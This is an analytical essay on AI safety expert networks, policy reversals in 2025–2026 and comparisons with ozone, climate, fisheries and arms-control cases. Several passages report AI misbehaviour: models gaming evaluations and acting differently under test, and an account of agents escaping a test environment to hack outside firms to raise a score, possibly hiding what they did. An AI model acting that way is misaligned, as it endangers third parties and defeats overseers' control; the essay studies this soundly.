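Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several groups had merged into a single epistemic community. One was effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Others came to the subject through longtermism, the view that the distant future deserves great moral weight, or through the study of threats to human survival. Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical member as a computer science student who reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the community's forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company to make AI safer, but still reads safety papers on the forums after work. Members spread in this way through companies, universities and policy organisations,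 and by 2023 politicians in Europe and America were asking them for advice.

The study is convincing about how newcomers join and absorb a common way of thinking, but less conclusive about whether there is one community. Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community by its shared values and methods of producing knowledge, which leaves out Haas's requirement that members agree on causes. They also chose places where committed members gather, so they were likely to find cohesion. We can learn little from their sample about a government tester in Singapore or a professor on the UN panel.

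*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the same study to warn that a group with its own jargon, heavy reliance on personal reputation and unusual influence on policy could become a monoculture. It proposes a code of conduct under which researchers would publish their materials and document their claims so that outsiders could challenge them. Cross would expect the same closeness to make the group last. Both effects are plausible, and a close-knit group would probably last just as long if it were wrong about something important.

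### Do they share values?

Experts within the safety field largely form one community. In May 2023 leading Western and Chinese experts signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would certainly be eliminated if it did nothing. Chinese and Western experts shared these values, but their governments' policies mostly differed, since China's 2023 rules on generative AI dealt chiefly with politically sensitive content.

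People outside the field who care just as much about AI's effects give priority to other harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simple view that any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as safety research, which would make someone who studies racial bias in a hiring system a safety researcher. They point out that many safety researchers and organisations talk as if the field were about catastrophes from future systems, which excludes that person.

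Some organisations are trying to bring the groups together. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026) reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries came to the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. A conference can show that people are willing to meet, but Haas's idea of an expert community requires more than that.

### Do they agree on causes?

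They disagree most here, and as with cholera, the disagreement affects which remedies people choose.

Safety researchers tend to locate the danger in the AI system. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the field began with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about threats to human existence. It gained a technical agenda from a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems:

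- Negative side effects, where a system does damage while pursuing its goal.
- Reward hacking, where it finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.
- Scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system when checking its work takes too much time or skill.
- Safe exploration, learning by trial and error without a disastrous error.
- Distributional shift, where a system meets conditions unlike those of its training.

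If these are the causes, the obvious remedies are to test models before release and improve their training. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces this concern, which predates the field, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. The essay observes that on this view the danger comes from the machine itself, whatever its users do.

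AI ethics researchers reject that starting point. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that harm comes from the people and companies that build and deploy automated systems, citing exploited workers, data taken without consent, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. In their view, talk of a future superintelligence lets companies avoid responsibility for what they are doing now. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose what they trained their models on and to answer for the results.

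Their older argument, that language models only stitch together plausible text, looks weak now that leading systems reach gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. But their argument about responsibility does not depend on it, because a more capable system gives its owner more power to misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt catastrophe for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that a new capability takes decades to change the economy after it is invented, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. People would therefore have time to keep control by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do without permission. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' security. They would rather make society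 better at withstanding attacks and accidents.

Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, and that at least 700 million were using leading systems every week by early 2026. This weakens the case for a slow transition but doesn't refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor are describing how far organisations rebuild their work around a technology, and a person can use a chatbot every week without changing much. How fast capabilities improve matters more to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control. If AI systems speed up AI research, which Bengio and colleagues consider plausible before 2030, audits and monitoring may have to adapt much faster than they have in other industries.

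### Do they agree on what counts as evidence?

Ozone scientists who disagreed about a reaction rate could measure it again in a laboratory. AI safety researchers often have to judge systems that nobody has built yet, so they rely on forecasts, theoretical arguments and experiments on today's models. Critics who study documented harms see much of this work as speculation. Safety researchers answer that waiting for harm is a poor method when the harm might be irreversible. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", and the UN panel describes it in similar terms.

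The field also developed partly outside the institutions that normally settle such disputes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual world, but may have lost some of academia's strengths. *Mind the Gap!* analysed more than 6,000 papers and found that safety and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own group. Each group's work therefore gets less scrutiny from the people most inclined to doubt it.

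Even the government testers, who share a fairly narrow task, have not settled basic questions. Singapore's institute has asked how to test a whole system rather than the model inside it, and Canada's has asked how much testers should disclose, since publishing a test on chemical weapons could help someone make them. The tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

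Expert groups have converged somewhat. The 2026 International AI Safety Report used scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, so an official assessment now includes a method that Ahmed and colleagues had found to be central to the safety community's culture. The institutes' joint guidance gives testers in ten jurisdictions a common procedure. But experts can agree on how to run a test and still disagree about what a worrying result implies about a future model.

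### Do they have a common policy aim?

The safety field broadly agrees that it should work on testing for dangerous capabilities, deciding in advance what level of danger should trigger new precautions, and keeping advanced systems under human control. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated their plans for doing this. Participants at the International Dialogues meeting in Beijing in March 2024 went further and discussed "red lines" that no AI system should cross.

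The field agrees less about how strongly to press for limits. The official assessments, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's, may not recommend policies at all, so people who work across these networks have to adjust what they say to each one. Bengio can sign a call for international red lines as a convener of the Dialogues, but he has to leave it out of the two assessments he leads.

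The safety field thus meets most of Haas's four conditions. Its members share values, a recognisable policy aim and, to a fair extent, beliefs about causes, but they have not settled on how to test those beliefs. If we include AI ethics researchers and sceptics of catastrophe, the wider group meets perhaps one condition, a general wish to prevent harm.

### Who would keep working without governments?

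The institute network would end if governments withdrew, since it consists of government bodies. The Chinese association would probably lose its purpose, because its main job is to represent China abroad. Tsinghua and the other members would still employ the experts.

The UN panel depends on a mandate more than on money. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources", so it has little dedicated funding to lose, and donors may contribute if they do so publicly. But the Assembly may reconsider the panel during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, before the members' terms end in February 2029. The United States could not end the panel alone, because the Assembly can decide by vote, whereas the IPCC needs consensus, but a general loss of interest could end it quite easily.

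The International AI Safety Report depends more on one government, because Britain commissioned it and employs much of its secretariat. If Britain pulled out, Mila could host a successor, and the report's licence lets anyone reuse the text. The report's more than 30 writers have a tested way of working together, so they could probably still produce a joint assessment. American climate scientists could not do so quickly after losing their own assessment. But the successor would lack the standing the original gained from being requested by governments.

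That plan relies heavily on Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel and has helped convene the Dialogues. If he retired or lost the confidence of one important government, three networks would suffer at once. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argued that meetings led by scientists can make AI safety less political, but warned that politicians can co-opt or blame supposedly independent experts.

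The International Dialogues would most easily survive a loss of government interest. They are cheap, foundations pay for them, and the Safe AI Forum became an independent non-profit in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). But the Chinese government would have to keep letting its scientists attend, and the US government would have to tolerate the contact. METR and similar evaluators could also continue on donations, as long as companies let them test models.

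Company safety teams would keep their salaries but answer only to their employers, which some of them don't want. In September 2026, scientists and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for outside institutions to set limits that the companies might not set themselves, according to International Business Times' *AI Developers Are Asking for Someone to Stop Them* (2026).

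## What happened to AI risk policy when governments cooled on it in 2025?

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump repealed the main US policy on AI risk. The British government kept its testing institute but removed "safety" from its name. Experts continued to test models and publish assessments, while the European Union, China and some US states continued to make rules. The US federal government returned to the issue in 2026, mainly because an American company had built a model alarmingly good at finding ways to break into software. Experts seem to have had little influence on when the government returned to the issue, but more on what it did next.

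### What governments had built

Government interest peaked in November 2023. At the Bletchley Park summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that month. President Biden had just signed an executive order requiring any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to notify the government and share its safety test results. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the American institute test their new models before release.

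By then, so many bodies were involved that it was hard to keep track of them. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) listed principles from the OECD and UNESCO, an EU law, a Council of Europe treaty, the safety institutes and two international expert assessments. They opposed putting these under one central agency. They argued that a loose network contains duplicates, so it can keep working when one part fails, much as the internet sends traffic around a broken cable. They published on the day the Paris AI summit opened in February 2025, when the American government's actions were already testing whether the network could do this.

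### What stopped and what only changed its name

In Paris, Vice President JD Vance told the other delegations that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement, which about 60 countries, including China, accepted. Vance objected to heavy regulation, while the British government complained that the statement included too little about national security.

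Days later Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It would no longer work on bias or free speech, but it kept studying how models might help people build weapons or attack computer networks. In June the Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept its voluntary testing agreements with companies, and its new tasks included evaluating foreign models and defending American firms against foreign rules.

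| | Before 2025 | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Developers of the largest models had to report safety tests | Trump repealed it in January |
| US institute | Tested models by agreement with companies | Changed its name in June and kept testing |
| UK institute | Tested models and ran the international assessment | Changed its name in February and kept doing both |
| UK legislation | The governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models | The government introduced no bill |
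| EU | The AI Act took effect in August 2024 | Duties for general-purpose models began in August, but in November the Commission proposed delaying other parts |
| China | Rules on generative AI dated from 2023 | The government required labels on AI-generated content and updated its safety framework |
| US states | California's governor vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024 | California and New York enacted frontier AI laws |

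Of the changes on that list, only the repeal of Biden's order ended a policy completely. It mattered a great deal because most of the leading companies are American and no other government could require them to report to Washington. "Loss of interest" also understates the White House's response, since it was paying close attention and disliked what it saw. In December 2025 Trump issued an order against state AI laws, and the Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Congress was less hostile, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI for years.

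### Did rivalry with China push the experts aside?

*Existential Risk* (Kalish, 2025), a thesis from William & Mary, an American university, offered an explanation while the reversal was still under way. Daniel Kalish studied the United States and China from 2015 to 2024 to find out why an international coalition of researchers, scientists and advocates had failed to win lasting influence there. He found that the AI safety community had many features of an epistemic community, but that competition between the great powers had limited what it could achieve. In the United States, early openness to regulation under Biden gave way to political fragmentation, pressure for deregulation and renewed interest in using AI for strategic advantage. In China, experts held positions in official institutions and the state supported principles of AI ethics, but policy put ideological conformity and national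 security first. Kalish concluded that even a strong community of experts can be sidelined when its aims conflict with a state's ideas about power and technological dominance.

Rivalry with China doesn't easily explain why American policy changed in 2025, because the rivalry was already intense under Biden, who began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. The president changed in January 2025, and Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's AI order. Kalish also cites fragmentation and deregulation, but those are domestic causes that could have sidelined the experts even without the rivalry.

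Kalish's argument holds up better for China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), concern about AI safety there began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. The concern gained standing when prominent Chinese experts attended the Bletchley summit and signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, but it remained secondary to economic growth. In February 2025, just after the period Kalish covers, those experts secured a Chinese association. It mainly represented China abroad, so it is compatible with Kalish's argument.

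Events in 2026 are harder to explain by competition, because the same American president, facing the same rival, started vetting AI models before release. Competition therefore can't always work against the experts. But Kalish's conclusion is conditional. When a model can break into foreign networks, or a foreign army might use it, testing becomes part of national power and no longer conflicts with competition. If so, we would expect a government to take up the parts of the safety agenda that concern hacking and espionage and leave the rest alone.

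### What specialists kept going

Risk assessment continued with little interruption. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, nine days after the repeal, and the second a year later. In between, the UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel. Testing also continued, both at the renamed institutes and outside government. In March 2025 METR estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete alone had been doubling about every seven months for six years. This figure was simpler and easier for ministers to remember than most safety research findings.

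Specialists also tried to keep attention on AI risk. Chinese and Western scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025, and that September more than 200 prominent people called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Resignations brought some of the publicity. Euronews (2026) reports that in February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who had left Anthropic, warned in an open letter that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig, who had left OpenAI, wrote of "deep reservations" about its strategy. Senator Bernie Sanders later brought Chinese and American computer scientists together for a public panel on AI as a threat to humanity. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) draws on the panel to argue that the two countries should assess risks jointly.

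Expert networks set standards more successfully during the lull than one might have predicted, but only where a government was asking for them. The clearest case is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict frontier AI bill in September 2024 and asked academics led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to advise on something better. Their June 2025 report recommended more openness from developers, a system for reporting incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The law Newsom signed in September 2025 includes all three, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

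This is good evidence that experts can shape binding rules while Washington is hostile, though Newsom had chosen which experts to listen to. He vetoed a bill that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had supported.

The EU similarly had independent experts lead the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose models, and Bengio chaired the group on reducing the most serious risks. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Most leading developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused. Like the engineers on the ozone technology panel, the experts were filling in the details of an existing law.

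Elsewhere, no law backed what experts agreed on. Researchers from several countries, including China and the United States, met in Singapore in April 2025 and agreed on research priorities. The second edition, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), is a research plan that no developer has to follow. It covers how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, and adds guidance on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

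Kerry and colleagues were partly right that a network can survive the failure of one part. Other bodies took over assessment and some of the standard-setting from the American government. California could impose binding rules on American companies because many of the biggest are based there. But only the federal government could control exports or order an intelligence agency to test a model.

### Washington changes its mind

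On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, including some that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the disclosure pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper.

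Officials soon began to discuss testing models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting them "just like an FDA drug". In May, Trump called off signing an order on the subject a few hours before the ceremony because it might slow American companies in their race with China. Less than two weeks later, he signed a similar one, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

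The text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dated 2 June. It works like this:

1. Officials set up a secret set of tests to measure how good a model is at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
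3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, so that hospitals, banks and utilities, for example, can repair their systems first.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. Its tests cover only hacking. The order does not mention biological weapons or loss of human control, which safety researchers worry about at least as much.

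On 12 June, ten days after the voluntary scheme began, the Commerce Department went much further. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was to return the next day, according to the German broadcaster DW.

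Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners, then launched it more widely after the administration agreed in July. The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump. Its report *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues that these steps together amount to compulsory licensing that no law authorizes. But the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had already reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

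### The break-ins

Anthropic's April announcement was about what a model could do, but on 21 July OpenAI reported an actual breach. Its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that the company had paused training because of it. Other developers disclosed hacking incidents that summer too.

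A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next. They wanted the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they were not asking for an immediate one. They argued that competition prevented any company from slowing down alone.

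The signers included people who build these systems, so officials could not easily dismiss them as outsiders. But it is hard to say how independent they were, because Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had already talked to White House officials about a need to slow down. So the statement was partly a warning from staff and partly a message that at least one employer wanted the government to hear.

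The UN panel responded in September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure. An IPCC report takes years. The panel's brief, which it released unedited so that world leaders would have it at the General Assembly, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), it offers two readings of the incident:

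- The simpler one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity, and that safeguards in general are not improving as fast as AI's capabilities.
- The more serious one is that the way developers now train agents can give them goals that nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better locks might not be enough, because a capable agent could understand a safeguard and plan around it.

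Bengio said researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, and that all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as a sign that more capable systems would stay controllable. That caution seems right, given that this was a single case and people did stop the agents. But the panel could study the case only because OpenAI disclosed it, which no international rule required.

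The panel is not allowed to recommend policies, but Bengio did so when he spoke to the UN Security Council. In the speech, published on 23 September as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for governments to license frontier AI like medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. Developers would have to prove to independent experts that a system was safe to train and use, report every security incident and buy liability insurance. He acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour the companies had warned about. The companies had also claimed that they were trapped in a race and would slow down if they could, and he replied that they could.

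### Why did interest return?

Rising capability explains the timing best. Between March and June 2026 the president, his party and the rivalry with China stayed the same, but Mythos now existed. Like the ozone hole, it was sudden and easy to grasp. The main difference is that the company announcing the danger had also created it. The break-ins cannot have caused the June order, since OpenAI disclosed them seven weeks later. They did more to strengthen the calls to slow down and to draw the UN's attention.

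Security and politics explain much of the form these policies took. The order gives the key decision to the NSA, while the standards agency that houses the renamed American institute is only to be consulted through the Commerce Department. Reuters reported that officials feared Chinese or Russian military intelligence would misuse advanced models. The administration may also have had a less respectable motive. It had been fighting Anthropic since February over the military's use of its models, and was trying in court to label the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the June controls had more to do with this feud than with fear of the model.

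The controls are the strongest evidence that the experts' groundwork did not matter. Governments had spent two and a half years building institutes that could measure dangerous capabilities, but the Commerce Department acted without any formal testing process or agreed threshold. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

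The June order points the other way. Before Hassett compared testing AI models before release to testing drugs, Mike Posner of New York University and others had made a similar proposal, according to a Just Security article whose writer works for Posner. The news site PPC Land says the order closely resembles the requirement that Trump had repealed 17 months earlier, except that it is voluntary. Conner thinks Biden's rules were small compared with what Trump has since assembled. Either way, officials who needed a policy in a hurry seem to have taken one that specialists had already worked out, although this is an inference from resemblance, because the order cites no expert work. That would be close to Haas's claim that experts gain power by shortening the list of options.

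The best example of an official openly relying on experts is Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. On 29 November the AI Security Institute wrote to him, and the next day he read parts of its letter aloud to a committee of MPs. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In one passage he read, the institute warned that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that nobody knew how far this might go. The institute also told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham said he wanted a G20 agreement in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the principle he proposed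 for it, that humans must always keep control of AI.

Even here, the letter probably did not change Burnham's mind. Liam Byrne, the MP who asked the question, mentioned that Burnham had already promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 plans. There was also evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. The letter gave Burnham the authority to say something alarming in public. He had the letter because the British government had renamed its institute in 2025 instead of closing it, which supports Haas's view that experts with official posts can outlast a change in political mood.

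The table sets the main decisions beside what prompted them and what they owed to experts.

| Decision | Immediate cause | Visible debt to experts |
|---|---|---|
| California's law, September 2025 | Newsom's veto of a stricter bill | Large: it follows the report he commissioned |
| June 2026 executive order | Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos | Moderate: it uses the idea of testing before release |
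| June 2026 export controls | Fear of foreign misuse, and perhaps a feud | None |
| Burnham's call for a G20 agreement | A cyberattack and worry about AI building AI | Large in the argument, unclear in the decision |

### What has not returned

Congress has not replaced the law-like duties that Trump repealed. Conner mentions two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. In June, members of both parties released a draft that would create federal rules but suspend some state AI laws. If Congress passed a weak version, it could undo some of what the states achieved while federal interest was absent.

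For now Washington relies on companies' promises. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and more oversight, and within nine hours the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them and have a committee of each board read the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called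 the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of turning the agreed steps into law.

The accord also borrows from safety researchers, who have long proposed outside audits. But each company can choose its own auditor, and nobody can fine a company that ignores the findings. Two months later VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported no new laws and no real enforcement. On 30 November, the day Burnham appeared before MPs, Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people.

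David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large laboratories can spread the fixed cost of compliance over a single family of models, but companies making many small, specialised models cannot. That is a real problem if the rules apply to everyone, but it largely disappears if they apply only above a certain level of capability, as Biden's reporting rule did in practice. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and alter them, so a high threshold would protect start-ups but leave a gap in the rules.

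Critics on the left share the suspicion but want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks that Trump is foolish to deny the need for rules and that Anthropic and OpenAI should not write them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but says Anthropic is a poor choice to set the pace because it is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead gains if everyone else has to slow down. Its warnings could still be true, and the UN panel and Britain's institute, which have nothing to sell, have given similar ones.

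The rules Washington has imposed took Anthropic's best models off the market for almost three weeks, so they do not look like capture by the leading companies. The greater worry is secrecy. The administration finished its model-testing framework in early August but has not published it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does stop them, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose access to the American models it needs to test.

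## What separated the networks that kept influence from those that lost it, and where does AI fall?

Expert networks kept their influence where they had allies in office and where no single government could stop their work. They usually lost it where following their advice would have immediately cost an industry money. None of them changed the behaviour of companies or states on its own authority. AI has a few large producers, as CFCs did, but in most other respects it is closer to nuclear weapons or mackerel fishing. AI researchers also depend on the companies they study for much of their evidence.

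### The cases side by side

The table shows how much of each job experts did without government backing. "Done" means they and private allies did it without any government's money or authority. "Partly" means they did some of it alone, or relied on a friendly agency or another government while the main one was uninterested. "Not done" means nobody did the job or governments did it themselves. These ratings are judgements, and another reader could reasonably rate several cells one step higher or lower.

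| Case | Monitoring | Assessment | Agenda | Standards | Binding behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1980–87 | Partly: NASA kept paying | Partly: scientists wrote the report, agencies sponsored it | Partly: campaigners sued, but under a federal law | Not done: engineers found the practical limits after the treaty | Not done: the spray-can ban lasted because it was law |
| Climate, 1985–88 | Partly: research institutes measured alongside public agencies | Partly: scientists spoke for themselves, UN bodies hosted them | Partly: a foundation paid for workshops, Canada hosted Toronto | Done: scientists proposed a limit on warming | Not done: Toronto's target obliged nobody to cut |
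| Climate since 2025 | Partly: outsiders can estimate American carbon dioxide, but not other gases well | Partly: universities nominate Americans, other governments run the IPCC | Partly: the Paris Agreement fixes the dates | Partly: scientists write the methods, governments approve the outline | Not done: Washington left the Paris Agreement |
| Northern cod, 1986–92 | Not done: the fisheries department ran the surveys | Partly: university researchers disputed its estimates | Not done: the department dismissed its critics | Not done: the department drew up the options | Not done: the minister set the catch |
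| Atlantic mackerel | Not done: governments pay for the surveys | Not done: governments commission the advice | Partly: seafood buyers pressed for a deal | Not done: the catch figure comes from ICES | Not done: governments set their own quotas |
| Nuclear arms, 1957–72 | Not done: weapons data were secret | Partly: scientists analysed missile defence, many as government advisers | Partly: Pugwash met privately, with Soviet state support | Partly: experts proposed limits first, some on government pay | Not done: two governments signed the treaty |
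| Nuclear arms since 2020 | Partly: satellite photographs show silos but not warheads | Done: private groups estimate every arsenal | Done: Pugwash and others still meet | Not done: nothing has replaced New START's limits | Not done: the limits expired |
| AI in 2025 | Partly: METR measured models, with companies' cooperation | Partly: Britain paid for the main report | Done: scientists issued warnings and held their own talks | Partly: California and the EU asked experts for advice | Not done: only governments made binding rules |

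Only four of the forty cells are marked "done", all for work that needs meetings and publications more than ships, satellites or police. The last column has the same entry in every row. Rockall haddock comes closest to an exception, but its Marine Stewardship Council label also depends on government-funded science. Bluefin tuna and whaling would look much like mackerel, because the governments' own commissions ran the science.

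### Which predictions survive?

Access to decision makers best distinguishes the networks that kept influence from those that lost it. It helped the American ozone scientists and arms controllers, and Britain's ozone scientists achieved little without it. Northern cod is the exception. Access seems to help when a government is distracted or divided, but to help much less when the experts' own employer has made the mistake.

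Consensus matters less than the theory suggests, since the whale scientists lost influence even though they were unanimous, while the American arms controllers kept it despite being divided. Consensus probably mattered more for the ozone treaty, where several countries had to make concessions.

Independence improved fisheries advice, but it did less to help expert networks survive. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases answered to no government, and the IPCC displaced it within a few years. The IPCC answers to 195 governments, and it kept working after its largest donor left. The US National Climate Assessment had one sponsor and stopped when that sponsor turned hostile.

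Having several sponsors explains networks' survival better than independence does, though it was not among the five predictions. NASA protected ozone research in the same way, since it had its own reasons to fund the work. But sponsors can also block one another, as they have over the IPCC's timetable.

Usable knowledge did not protect anyone in bad years, as the fisheries cases show. It helps later, when officials want to act, as it did with the tuna commission's catch limit and the White House estimate of cancer deaths.

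The cases cannot settle whether cohesion gives a network more influence, as Cross hypothesised. The Pugwash friendships support the hypothesis, but the arms controllers' factions do not. Cross called for comparative research to test it, but these histories have no common measure of cohesion, so ranking the networks by it would be guesswork.

### Did something else do the work?

Experts can look influential because they were present when something else changed a government's mind. In *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, a review of research on international regimes (the rules and institutions through which states cooperate), Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996) sorted explanations into schools that emphasise states' interests, the distribution of power, and knowledge. Haas belongs to the knowledge school. The review also treats why regimes form and why they last as separate questions, which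 is useful here because the answers differ.

One interest-based explanation is that limits bind when industry can afford them. This fits DuPont, the depleted whaling fleets, the overruled advice on cod and mackerel, and perhaps the Soviet leaders who gave up missile defence. Ozone is a partial exception, because governments signed the treaty before DuPont could sell its main refrigerant substitute. The substitute better explains how quickly governments tightened the treaty than why they signed it.

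Power explains well which agreements came into being. The United States shaped the ozone treaty and the IPCC, and it was one of only two parties to the ABM Treaty. On climate, Washington did not want binding cuts, and even the strongest scientific case did not produce them. But experts inside the American government helped change its position on ozone, so power and knowledge both help explain that treaty. Power is worse at explaining survival, since the IPCC should have collapsed in 2025 if it had depended on American support.

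Focusing events explain when governments act better than they explain what governments decide. Governments had already scheduled ozone talks before the ozone hole was reported, and had asked for a climate panel before the American heat wave of 1988. An event can also come too late to be useful, as the collapse of the cod did. New START's expiry was just as visible, but it has not led to a successor treaty.

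Interests therefore best explain whether a limit binds. Experts had more influence on whether a workable proposal was ready when a government wanted one. Haas gave the ozone community a larger role than this, but governments would have struggled to produce such proposals on short notice.

### The cases nobody studies

Scholars learn about expert networks mostly from problems that led to a treaty, a commission or a well-known dispute. They write little about groups of specialists who raised an alarm, got no response and returned to their research.

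Suppose experts warn about 100 problems and have friends in office for 80 of them. Governments sign treaties on 8 of those 80 and on 2 of the other 20. The chance of a treaty is 10 percent either way, so friends in office make no difference. But a scholar who studies only the ten treaties will find that eight involved friends in office, and may well conclude that access was essential. The finding about access above is open to this objection.

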